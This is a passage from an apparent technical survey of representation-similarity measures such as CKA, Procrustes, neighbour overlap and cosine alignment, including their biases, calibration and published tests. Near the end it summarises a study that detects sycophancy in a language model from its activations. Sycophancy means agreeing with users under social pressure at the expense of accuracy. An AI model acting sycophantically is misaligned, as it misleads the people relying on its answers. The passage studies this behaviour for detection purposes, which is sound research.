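Samples far from the dataset mean tend to have long rows, so they count for more in CKA than in a plain average of PNKA. The two can still be very close. For pairs of image classifiers trained from different random initializations, the average PNKA was within 0.01 of CKA in all six combinations of three architectures and two datasets. For ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, both were 0.925.

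Individual scores varied much more. Most images had high PNKA, but a few had low values, and the classifiers disagreed or made mistakes more often on those. (An image counted as correctly classified only if all six networks of that architecture got it right.) When the researchers blurred or distorted 10% of the test images, those images also scored lower than the rest. Low PNKA is therefore a useful warning about an input, although an image that is hard to classify could produce both the unstable representation and the error.

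The fairness results depend even more on having a score for each sample. Kolling and colleagues found that, on tabular data, group-fairness constraints, which govern how a model treats whole groups, mostly changed the representations of a small subset of people. Individual-fairness constraints, which govern how it treats similar people, changed the representations of nearly everyone.

They also applied PNKA to GloVe, a set of word vectors, and to versions that other researchers had altered to remove gender stereotypes. Each case in the standard test has four word pairs, and the test checks which pair lies closest to the direction from "she" to "he". With the original GloVe, the pair that is gendered by definition (such as waiter and waitress) came closest in 80.2% of cases, and the stereotyped pair (such as doctor and nurse) in 10.9%. With GN-GloVe, one of the altered versions, these figures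 were 97.7% and 1.4%.

PNKA was lowest for the words that are gendered by definition, which GN-GloVe should have left alone. Measuring each word's component along the gender direction confirmed that GN-GloVe had mainly strengthened it in words like "waitress" instead of weakening it in words like "nurse". The per-sample cosine between old and new vectors did not distinguish these words, because it was mostly between 0 and 0.5 for every group.

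A sample's PNKA depends on the other samples in the dataset. In the example with one displaced sample, the other 99 have a PNKA of 0.99 instead of 1, even though they did not move. If many samples move, a sample that stayed in place can have a low PNKA.

### Nearest-neighbour overlap and CKNNA

PNKA and CKA take every pair of samples into account, and the largest similarities dominate both. Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the samples closest to each point. Let $N_k^X(i)$ be the $k$ samples nearest to sample $i$ in the layer, leaving out $i$ itself, and let $N_k^Y(i)$ be the $k$ nearest in the reference. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

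$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\right|$$

As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* explains, neighbour overlap depends only on the rank order of the distances. Any change that preserves each sample's set of neighbours leaves the overlap at 1, even if it changes the global shape enough to lower CKA.

CKA and mean cosine can also be nearly perfect when the arrangement of samples within clusters is lost. Suppose that 100 samples form two clusters of 50, centred at −10 and +10 on the first coordinate, and that positions within each cluster vary along the second coordinate with variance 1. The reference has the same clusters, but with the positions inside each one shuffled at random. The separation between the clusters carries 100 times as much variance as the positions within them, so CKA stays above 0.999. The mean cosine is about 0.99. With $k=10$, however,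 the neighbour overlap falls to about 10/49, or 0.20, the value expected from choosing neighbours at random within a cluster.

The main difficulty is choosing $k$. Two unrelated spaces have an expected overlap of $k/(n-1)$, which is about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 samples and rises to 1 when $k$ covers the whole dataset. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also uses a measure that doesn't require $k$. This measure builds a minimum spanning tree in each space, which is the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the samples, and counts the links the two trees share.

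Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of samples. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) argues that the representations of different models converge as the models improve. Its evidence includes a rise in neighbour overlap between language and vision models as the language models get better, measured with $k=10$ on 1,024 image-text pairs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with up to about a million pairs and found that the trend weakened as the pool grew. In a small pool, a sample's ten nearest neighbours may have only a broad topic in common with it, so two models are more likely to share them.

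CKNNA (centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment) lies between neighbour overlap and CKA. It keeps the centred similarities but counts only pairs that are neighbours in both spaces. As *RL's Razor* (2025) writes it, $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are neighbours in both the layer and the reference, and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathrm{CKNNA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}$$

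This version ignores pairs that are neighbours in only one space, so two spaces that share very few neighbours can still score high. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) writes the denominator using each space's alignment with itself. If we find neighbours separately for each of these terms, unshared neighbours stay in the denominator and lower the score. The two versions can give quite different values for the same data.

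When $k$ covers every sample, CKNNA becomes CKA (apart from each sample's similarity to itself, which some versions leave out). Varying $k$ can therefore show whether two spaces agree locally or globally. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the trend towards agreement between language and vision models grew stronger as $k$ fell, so the models came to agree mainly on which items are close to each other. On a dataset of materials, *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* found that CKNNA rose steadily with $k$, but the ranking of models hardly changed.

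### Orthogonal Procrustes

Orthogonal Procrustes compares the coordinates directly after removing the rotation. With both spaces centred and of equal width, it finds the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that brings the reference as close as possible to the layer:

$$\min_Q \|X - YQ\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\max_Q \mathrm{tr}(X^\top YQ)$$

Minimising the distance is thus the same as maximising a trace. The matrix is $M = X^\top Y$, whose trace gave the mean cosine in the previous section. Its singular value decomposition is $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ has the non-negative singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ on its diagonal. The best rotation is $Q = VU^\top$, which turns $MQ$ into $U\Sigma U^\top$ and raises the trace to the sum of the singular values. Dividing by the sizes of the two matrices gives a score between 0 and 1:

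$$\mathrm{Procrustes\ similarity} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}$$

If every row has length 1, the denominator is $n$ and the score is the highest mean cosine that any rotation can produce. Subtracting the ordinary mean cosine from this score gives the part of the disagreement that a rotation can remove.

CKA uses the same singular values but squares them, since $\|M\|_F^2 = \sum_i\sigma_i^2$. This makes CKA more sensitive to the largest shared directions, as Yamins and Nayebi point out. The 100-feature example from the previous section shows both effects:

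| Change to the 100 features | Mean cosine | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move every feature one column along | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiply one feature by 10 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Do both | 0 | 0.77 | 0.20 |

With both changes, Procrustes alignment raises the cosine to 0.77, the value the stretch alone would give, so the reordering caused the rest of the drop.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* shows that the Procrustes distance between two representation spaces limits how far apart the outputs of their best linear readouts can be.

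Published Procrustes scores differ in what they compare. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of similarity analysis in neuroscience, reduces each population of neurons to its top 15 principal components before fitting the rotation. This makes the widths equal and leaves fewer parameters to fit, but the score then covers only the directions with the most variance.

Researchers need a proper distance to cluster many networks by similarity. Williams and colleagues use the arccosine of the similarity score because 1 minus the score can violate the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from network A to network C can exceed the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C. In one layer of a large collection of image networks, about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs were involved in at least one violation.

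### Fitted linear maps

A rotation cannot undo an uneven stretch, but a general linear map can. Linear regression finds the matrix $W$ that best predicts the centred reference from the centred layer. The score is the share of the reference's variance that it explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\|Y - XW\|_F^2}{\|Y\|_F^2}$$

Applying any invertible linear map to the layer leaves the best fit unchanged, because $W$ can absorb the inverse. Regression is therefore a natural choice for measuring what a linear decoder could extract, and Procrustes is better if the relative size of the features matters.

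Unlike the other scores, $R^2$ depends on the direction of prediction. In the previous section's deleted-feature example, it is 1 when predicting the reduced space from the full one and 0.99 in the other direction. Because 0.99 looks like success despite the missing feature, $R^2$ is also worth computing for each feature or principal component.

Overfitting is a serious problem for a linear map because it has so many parameters. For width 768, $W$ has 589,824 entries. If the layer and the reference are unrelated Gaussian noise, regression on 1,000 inputs still explains about 77% of the variance in those inputs, and with 769 inputs or fewer it explains all of it. On new inputs the map would explain nothing. The standard precaution is to fit the map on some inputs and compute $R^2$ on others. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, also helps if the researcher chooses the penalty strength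 without using the test inputs.

Procrustes can overfit too, because a rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters. The two sets of noise from the previous section, with 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, score about 0.91 on CKA, and their Procrustes similarity is also above 0.9 if we fit and test the rotation on the same inputs. PNKA also scores them high, because each row includes the sample's large inner product with itself. Neighbour overlap excludes the sample itself, and with $k=10$ it stays at the chance level of about 0.10.

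More flexible comparisons generally need more data. In tests on convolutional networks, Williams and colleagues found that measures invariant to all invertible linear maps needed more inputs to converge than those invariant only to rotations. One rotation-based measure, which treated every neuron at every image position as a separate dimension, was still rising at 10,000 images.

### What a high or low CKA implies for the other measures

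The bound from Yamins and Nayebi in the previous section, on how badly a linear map can fit when CKA is high, relies on the fact that linear CKA close to 1 forces Procrustes similarity to be high. When the two Gram matrices are each scaled to Frobenius norm 1, the squared distance between them is $2(1-\mathrm{CKA})$, so high CKA means they are close. Some rotation and overall scale must then bring the vectors themselves close together. Because this rotation and scaling is a linear map, the best regression fit must be at least as good.

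How close to 1 CKA has to be depends on how the variance is spread. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variances of the reference's principal components, and let $p = (\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ be its effective number of dimensions. For two spaces of width $D$, their bound becomes

$$1 - R^2 \le 2\sqrt{\frac{D\,(1-\mathrm{CKA})}{p}}$$

When the variance is spread evenly across directions, $p = D$ and this is the bound from the previous section. If a layer of width 768 has only 10 effective dimensions, CKA must exceed 0.997 before the bound guarantees anything, because the high-variance directions alone can produce a CKA of 0.99 even when many low-variance directions do not match.

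Yamins and Nayebi also derive a better rate for families of representations with a fixed number of dimensions, none of which has variance close to zero. For these families, the unexplained share shrinks in proportion to $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ instead of its square root. Both guarantees hold only for the inputs in the sample and only for linear CKA.

The implication fails in the other direction. In the duplication example from the previous section, a linear map connects the two networks perfectly in both directions, while the stricter scores fall as the number of copies grows:

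| Copies | Linear map $R^2$ | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Rescaled neurons, and extra neurons that add nothing to the network's function, can lower CKA in the same way.

The proposed correction counts each distinct feature once. It groups neurons that are copies of one another up to scale, normalises each group's pattern, and computes CKA from one pattern per group. Yamins and Nayebi prove that this corrected CKA equals 1 when linear maps connect two networks exactly at two adjacent layers, provided that the task uses every remaining feature and none is redundant. The correction relies on individual neurons having meaningful axes, and their theory gives no such axes for a transformer's residual stream. For residual-stream vectors, a linear map tested on held-out data is a more practical check on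 a low CKA.

Similarity measures often disagree in practice. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison by Soni and colleagues in which ridge regression and CKA scores correlated at 0.67 across a collection of models. They suggest that redundant or rescaled features could explain the gap, but so could uneven sampling of neurons in the brain recordings. The correlation alone does not show which explanation is right.

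### The order of checks when cosine is low and CKA is high

It makes sense to start with measures that have no fitted parameters, then move to more flexible ones. A general linear map can undo an offset, a rotation or a stretch, so a researcher who starts with regression will get a good score without learning which of them occurred.

1. Centre both spaces and recompute the per-sample cosines. If they rise to nearly 1, the cause was an offset. If they are all close to −1, the vectors have reversed.
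2. Shuffle which sample goes with which and recompute CKA. If the shuffled score is almost as high as the real one, there are too few inputs for the width of the layer, and the high CKA needs no further explanation.
3. Compute the neighbour overlap at a few values of $k$. If it is near chance for small $k$ and well above chance for large $k$, the spaces agree only on the broad arrangement, such as the main clusters.
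4. Plot the distribution of PNKA. A small group of low scores points to particular inputs, which may be worth examining separately before fitting anything to the whole dataset.
5. Fit a Procrustes rotation on half of the inputs and compute the per-sample cosines on the other half. If they are close to 1, a rotation, reflection or reordering explains the original disagreement.
6. If the rotation falls short, fit a linear map in each direction and test it on held-out inputs. Success in both directions indicates uneven stretching. Success in only one suggests that one space has lost something the other still has. If both fail, the relationship may be non-linear, or the spaces may match only in the large directions that dominate CKA.

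Applying the rotation from step 5 before the old readout also gives the stricter readout test from the previous section, without further fitting.

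## Tests that show where CKA misleads

Because CKA weights principal components by their squared variance, removing small ones can have little effect on the score, while adding one large component can lower it. Researchers have tested both cases by altering representations in known ways. Other tests change only the number of samples or the choice of inputs.

### Deleting small components

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) that a good similarity measure should fall once a representation loses components that a probe needs. They tested this on BERT base, a language model with layers of width 768. They removed more and more principal components from the last layer, starting with the smallest, and compared what remained with the original. At each stage they also trained a linear probe to classify sentence sentiment.

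A drop in similarity counted as detectable once the score fell below that between two BERT models pretrained from different random seeds. The probe's accuracy began at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Measure | Components deleted before the drop is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA (a CCA measure) | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

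By the time CKA registered a difference, only about 23 of the 768 components were left.

The squared weighting accounts for this. If $Y$ is a copy of $X$ without some of its components, the remaining patterns match exactly and both scores depend only on the variances $\lambda_i$:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}}, \qquad \mathrm{Procrustes} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i}}$$

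Suppose the variance of the $i$-th component is proportional to $1/i$. Keeping the largest 23 of 768 components then discards 48% of the variance. Procrustes falls to 0.72, but CKA is still 0.99.

The 97% figure depends on the baseline. Two BERT models trained from different seeds differ quite a lot, so a score has to fall a long way to drop below the score between them. A researcher who compares a layer with its own earlier checkpoint would expect a value very close to 1, and so would notice the loss sooner.

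Greater sensitivity can also make it harder to match corresponding layers across networks. PWCCA detected the deletions earliest, but it placed layer 7 of one BERT model further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of the same model. CKA matched corresponding layers more reliably than PWCCA or Procrustes. Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialization adds noise mainly to the unimportant components, so a measure that gives these components more weight picks up the noise along with any lost information. They recommend Procrustes as a compromise.

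### Moving a group of points

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied the opposite problem, in which CKA falls although little of importance has changed. They take a centred representation, leave a share $\rho$ of the samples in place, and move all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, the CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

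$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{p}$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the samples that stayed and $p$ is the effective number of dimensions of the original. The move creates a component that separates the moved samples from the rest, and its variance grows with the square of the distance. Eventually no other component in the altered copy has any weight. CKA then depends only on how much this one split contributed to the original.

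To test this, they drew 10,000 points from a cube with sides of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions and another 10,000 from a similar cube beside it, then moved the second cube away in a random direction. The arrangement within each cube did not change, and the two cubes remained separate. The expected scores for this design are:

| Distance moved | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
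| 10 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

Two random points in the same cube are typically about 13 apart, so a move of 10 is not extreme. At the start, the split between the cubes accounts for less than 0.4% of the variance, so CKA falls far when the split comes to dominate the variance. Procrustes also falls, but much more slowly, because it does not square the variances.

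In the experiment, linear CKA dropped below 0.2, as did CKA with a commonly used radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which assigns lower similarity to points that are farther apart. CKA was unaffected when the RBF kernel was so narrow that only very close points counted as similar.

The same thing happened with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer's representations of 10,000 images and moved one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted representations fell almost to 0, even though a single linear classifier could still label more than 90% of the images correctly in both. Moving one image also lowered CKA, but only when it was moved very far.

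Whether these low scores are errors depends on what the comparison is meant to detect. The distance between the groups changed, and this would affect a readout that uses the direction of the move, but a following layer with weights perpendicular to that direction would produce the same output as before.

Outliers with this effect also occur naturally. In large networks, many late layers can have high CKA with one another, a pattern called "block structure". Earlier work traced this pattern to a few dominant data points, and the theorem explains how so few points can control the score.

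### Rewriting a network's CKA map

A stronger test changes the network itself. Researchers often compare architectures using CKA maps, which are grids of the scores between every pair of layers. Davari and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network further to match a CKA map of their choice while keeping its outputs the same.

| Target for the CKA map | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
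| High CKA between first and last layers | 85.4% |
| High CKA between all layers | 85.5% |
| Low CKA between all layers | 85.4% |

They produced CKA maps that look like a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracy no lower than 85.3%. They also altered wide ResNet-34 networks, which normally show the block structure, so that their maps looked almost the same as a narrow network's, with little change in accuracy.

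A plot of the last hidden layer of the network with high CKA between all layers showed that part of one class had moved away from all the other points. The training objective did not require this shift, but it is the kind of change the paper's theorem describes.

These networks are artificial, and Davari and colleagues say the problematic changes may never arise in many applications. But the results show that networks with similar accuracy can have very different CKA maps, so a difference between two maps does not establish that the networks solve the task differently. High CKA scores can also mislead. In the early layers, a network trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels had fairly high CKA with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one, although their filters looked very different. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures, including Procrustes, and plotting the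 representations.

### A kernel built from neighbours

*Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) proposes another response, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), which changes the table of similarities so that distant points cannot dominate it. For each sample, MKA keeps only the similarities to the $k$ nearest neighbours and scales them so that every row of the table has the same sum. An outlier therefore has no more influence than any other sample. The rest of the calculation resembles CKA, except that MKA centres only the rows.

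Islam and colleagues repeated the test with two separated clusters. CKA again gave low scores, while MKA settled at a higher, stable value as the distance between the clusters grew. In another test, they arranged 500 points in five concentric rings and merged the rings one by one until a single ring remained. MKA ranked the stages correctly for every value of $k$ they tried, but CKA with the usual RBF bandwidth did not.

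On the ReSi benchmark, MKA had the best average rank for vision models, but CKA was clearly best for language models. A simpler version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours often did as well as MKA or better. A measure that ignores the distance between clusters also cannot detect changes in that distance, even when they matter.

### Few samples and many dimensions

Because of the diagonal of the Gram matrix, CKA can also be high for representations that have nothing in common, such as the two sets of random noise in the previous sections.

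Each diagonal entry is a sample's squared length, which is about $D$ for random vectors with $D$ independent entries of variance 1. The off-diagonal entries are as likely to be positive as negative, with a typical size of $\sqrt{D}$. When we multiply two unrelated tables entry by entry, the off-diagonal products largely cancel, but the $n$ diagonal products are all positive and add up to about $nD^2$. Each table's squared norm is about $nD^2 + n^2D$, so

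$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nD^2}{nD^2+n^2D} = \frac{D}{D+n}$$

Each diagonal entry compares a sample only with itself, so the diagonal contains no information about how samples relate to one another. With many more samples than neurons, the off-diagonal entries outweigh the diagonal and the bias becomes small.

In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) tested how the number of features affects CKA. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 samples and 1,024 features with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 features. An approximation they quote implies that the ordinary CKA score rises from about 0.07 to 0.71 over this range, even though the matrices have no real similarity. It is therefore unsafe to compare ordinary CKA scores across layers of different widths.

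Another test compared two image networks with recordings of brain activity from people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA rose through the layers of both networks, which could easily be mistaken for a finding about the brain. But shuffling the pairing of recordings and pictures barely lowered the scores for functional MRI, and did not lower them at all for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head. After the bias was corrected, the MRI data showed a small positive similarity to the networks and the MEG data showed none.

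### The unbiased estimator and its limits

The correction removes the diagonals. Let $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{L}$ be the Gram matrices before centring, with their diagonals set to 0, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of ones. The unbiased estimate of CKA's numerator, up to a constant factor, is

$$H(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde{K}\tilde{L}) - \frac{2\,\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde{K}\tilde{L}\mathbf{1}}{n-2} + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde{K}\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde{L}\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right]$$

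The first term multiplies the tables entry by entry as before, and the other two take care of the centring. *Debiased CKA* uses this estimate in all three places:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}} = \frac{H(K,L)}{\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}}$$

For unrelated representations it is close to 0 at any width. It can be slightly negative by chance, unlike the ordinary version.

The choice of CKA estimator can reverse a result. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) studies representations averaged over the tokens that a language model generates. Adding random noise to these averages or shuffling the pairs raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA.

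Debiased CKA corrects for having a limited number of inputs, but not for having a limited number of neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that if a researcher records only some of the neurons, the score is too low on average. With $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ neurons recorded from populations that have $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ effective dimensions, it is approximately the true CKA multiplied by

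$$\sqrt{r_a\,r_b}, \qquad\text{where}\quad r_a = \frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1} \quad\text{and}\quad r_b = \frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}$$

In one of their simulations, the two populations had a true CKA of 1 and 300 effective dimensions each. With 200 neurons from each, the formula gives a debiased score of only 0.40. If the effective dimensions far outnumber the recorded neurons, the score can be close to 0 even when the true CKA is 1.

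Chun and colleagues propose an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling, and it recovered the true value in this simulation. It must be computed from the activations, because a Gram matrix has already summed the neurons' contributions. Bias from sampling neurons mainly affects brain recordings, where electrodes reach only a small fraction of the cells. In an artificial network, researchers can usually read every neuron in a layer, but the bias returns if they keep only a random subset to save memory.

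### Null calibration and the claim that models converge

Debiasing is specific to CKA, and it does not cover the common practice of comparing many layers and reporting the best match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* addresses both problems by building a null baseline from the data. The researcher shuffles the pairing of the samples many times and computes the score each time. The threshold $\tau$ is the value that only about 5% of these shuffled scores exceed, and the calibrated score is

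$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

With a threshold of 0.92, a raw CKA of 0.95 becomes 0.38. A perfect match still scores 1, and anything at or below the threshold scores 0.

Searching for the best-matching pair of layers in two models raises the top CKA score expected by chance. A model with 32 layers and another with 24 give 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above their average. In simulations of pure noise, the best CKA score was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum did not solve this. The researcher has to shuffle the samples in one model, using the same order for every layer, then find the best match again and compare the real maximum with the maxima from the shuffled data.

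This matters for the claim that models converge on a shared representation as they improve, because better models also tend to be wider and deeper. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeated the original comparison with 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 pairs of language and vision models. It measured how strongly each score correlated with the capability of the language model:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
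|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The paper therefore proposes the "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends on the distances between close points, showed no alignment after calibration. So the models seem to agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

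A correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86, but it is not zero. The result also removes less of the original evidence than it may seem to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, by Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, points out that the paper that proposed convergence relied on neighbour overlap and described its own CKA trend as very weak.

In the same work, from May 2026, Bangachev and colleagues question whether results about random matrices explain why wider models score higher. Real representations are highly structured, and across 30 models the raw vectors did not become closer to perpendicular as width increased. The researchers suggest that wider spaces let a model keep different attributes more separate, which would make the similarity between models real. This objection applies more to the explanation than to the calibration, which shuffles the models' own representations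 and does not require their entries to be random.

However, the trend in the neighbour results weakened in the much larger pool of samples that *Back into Plato's Cave* used. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of the accompanying fall in overlap to the pool's size. The paper also found that the minimum-spanning-tree measure adds little on these data, because about 88% of the links that the trees shared joined a sample to its single nearest neighbour.

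### Which inputs the score covers

Even with enough samples and a good estimator, CKA measures similarity only on the inputs in the dataset. If those inputs come from many categories, the differences between categories can easily dominate the score.

For example, suppose two models place the centres of 100 categories in the same arrangement but agree on nothing within a category. Half of each model's variance lies between categories, spread evenly over 99 dimensions, and the other half lies within them, spread over 700. With plenty of samples, CKA is

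$$\frac{1/99}{1/99 + 1/700} = 0.88$$

If we use images from just one category, debiased CKA is about 0.

*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that this happens with real vision models. On a broad set of images, the lowest-capacity models had the highest CKA scores. The paper attributes this to small models having little room for anything beyond the category structure that any competent classifier needs. Using only pictures of dog breeds revealed disagreements between architectures that the broad set had hidden. This test removes coarse differences, such as those between dogs and cars, but some category structure remains because breeds are categories too.

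Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) tested whether the ranking of model pairs by CKA stays the same when the dataset changes. In *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, they computed CKA between all pairs of 64 vision models on 23 datasets. For each pair of datasets, they then correlated the model pairs' scores on one with their scores on the other. The average correlation was 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Models that look similar on one dataset will usually look similar on another, but there are many exceptions.

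Consistency across datasets depended most on how the models were trained. It was highest between self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled images, and lowest between models trained on labelled images and models trained on captioned images. Training method and training data overlapped in this collection, so the study cannot fully separate their effects. Aircraft photographs and medical images gave rankings that differed from those of almost every other dataset. Ciernik and colleagues also found that middling scores varied more between datasets than very high or very low ones.

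*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) recommends combining natural inputs with controlled ones that separate features which usually occur together. It also recommends testing on categories left out of the original analysis.

### Following individual features

A single score for a whole layer cannot show which features two layers share. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, compared CKA with a method that tracks individual features. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the training data). They fitted a sparse autoencoder to each layer at many points in training. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Each of the dictionary's 960 entries is a candidate feature.

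One study matched features across layers and epochs by checking whether the same images activated them. Early in training, many features moved towards earlier layers, by about 2.5 layers on average where the movement was strongest. Movement towards deeper layers was rare and never involved more than about 4% of the features at any starting point.

Computing CKA between layer 8 after the first epoch and the other layers and epochs produced one general trend. The CKA map did not show that features from the same starting point followed very different paths. This is unsurprising given the squared weighting, because one feature among hundreds usually accounts for very little of the variance.

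Järve and colleagues made this comparison by eye, from a single starting point. A sparse autoencoder may also miss a feature that is still there, making it seem to have disappeared. The example shows that quite varied changes can occur even when the CKA map is smooth, but it does not measure how often this happens.

### Controls for a CKA score

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports its sampling conditions well. It gives the sample count of 25,000 and the layer widths of 1,024 and 2,048, states that it uses the unbiased estimator, and reports that shuffled pairs scored at most 0.00054. Even with this many samples, ordinary CKA would give random noise of these widths a score of about 0.05.

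The other problems need controls of their own:

| What to report | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Number of samples, layer widths and estimator | How much the score could owe to the diagonal |
| The score for shuffled pairs | Whether the real score is above chance |
| The best score from each shuffle, if the paper reports the best layer match | How much the search raised the score |
| CKA without the largest component, and without the most distant samples | Whether a few directions or inputs determine the result |
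| Procrustes and neighbour overlap for the same data | Whether smaller components and local arrangements also match |
| CKA within single categories as well as across all of them | Whether the models agree on more than the broad categories |

The shuffle must account for any grouping in the data. For example, tokens from the same text resemble one another, so shuffling them individually breaks up the texts and can make the null baseline too low. Shuffling whole texts, or using one vector per text, avoids this.

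## Tests that show where cosine alignment misleads

Unlike CKA, cosine alignment as most papers compute it does not subtract each space's mean before the comparison, so any direction that all the vectors share counts as agreement. A badly chosen reference can also make the cosine score too low, because related vectors then look unrelated.

### A direction that every vector shares

In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh found strong anisotropy in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, meaning that vectors for randomly chosen words pointed in similar directions. In GPT-2's last layer, their average cosine was close to 1. The common direction has the same effect as the shared offset in the earlier four-sample example, which gave unrelated vectors a cosine of 0.99.

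Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) ran into the same problem in *Gotta Catch them all*, a study of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model from Google, 948 situations in which someone applies social pressure. They ran each situation under a neutral system prompt and under three personas, one that agrees out of warmth, one that agrees to win approval and one that agrees to avoid conflict. For the same situation, the activations under two different personas had a cosine of about 0.99.

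Activations for different personas in the same situation had a cosine of about 0.99, and so did activations for the same persona in two different situations. A component common to all the prompts would explain both results. Jain and colleagues instead conclude that the content of the situation dominates the activations, but in that case changing the situation should have lowered the cosine.

To isolate the effect of each persona, they subtracted the neutral activation for the same situation:

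$$\delta_k^i = a_k^i - a_{\text{neutral}}^i$$

Here $a_k^i$ is the activation for situation $i$ under persona $k$. The subtraction removes whatever all prompts share and anything the situation contributes equally under both personas. After this step, clustering without labels separated the personas perfectly at layer 18, and linear probes did so from layer 14 onwards. A language model that judged only the written answers identified the condition 57.8% of the time.

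Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.99 are still about 0.14 apart, and a probe can use a gap of that size if it is consistent across samples.

The perfect separation may partly reflect the wording of the prompts, because each persona had its own system prompt. In a version without persona prompts, where only the situation encouraged one kind of agreement, probes still reached 96.7% at layer 18. Probes trained on one version transferred poorly to the other. After the researchers removed an offset specific to the persona prompts, transfer accuracy rose to 81.7% at layer 22.

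Subtracting the neutral activation leaves a second shared direction. All three personas generally move the model towards agreement, and the largest components of their differences from neutral are nearly parallel. A cosine between those differences would mostly measure this common movement. Comparing what distinguishes the personas would require subtracting the average of the three differences as well.

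### A few dominant coordinates

A few very large coordinates can inflate the cosine even if the other coordinates are unrelated. In 2021 William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel called these "rogue dimensions" and found that often one to three of them dominated the cosine in models such as BERT and GPT-2. These dimensions were not the ones that most affected the models' behaviour.

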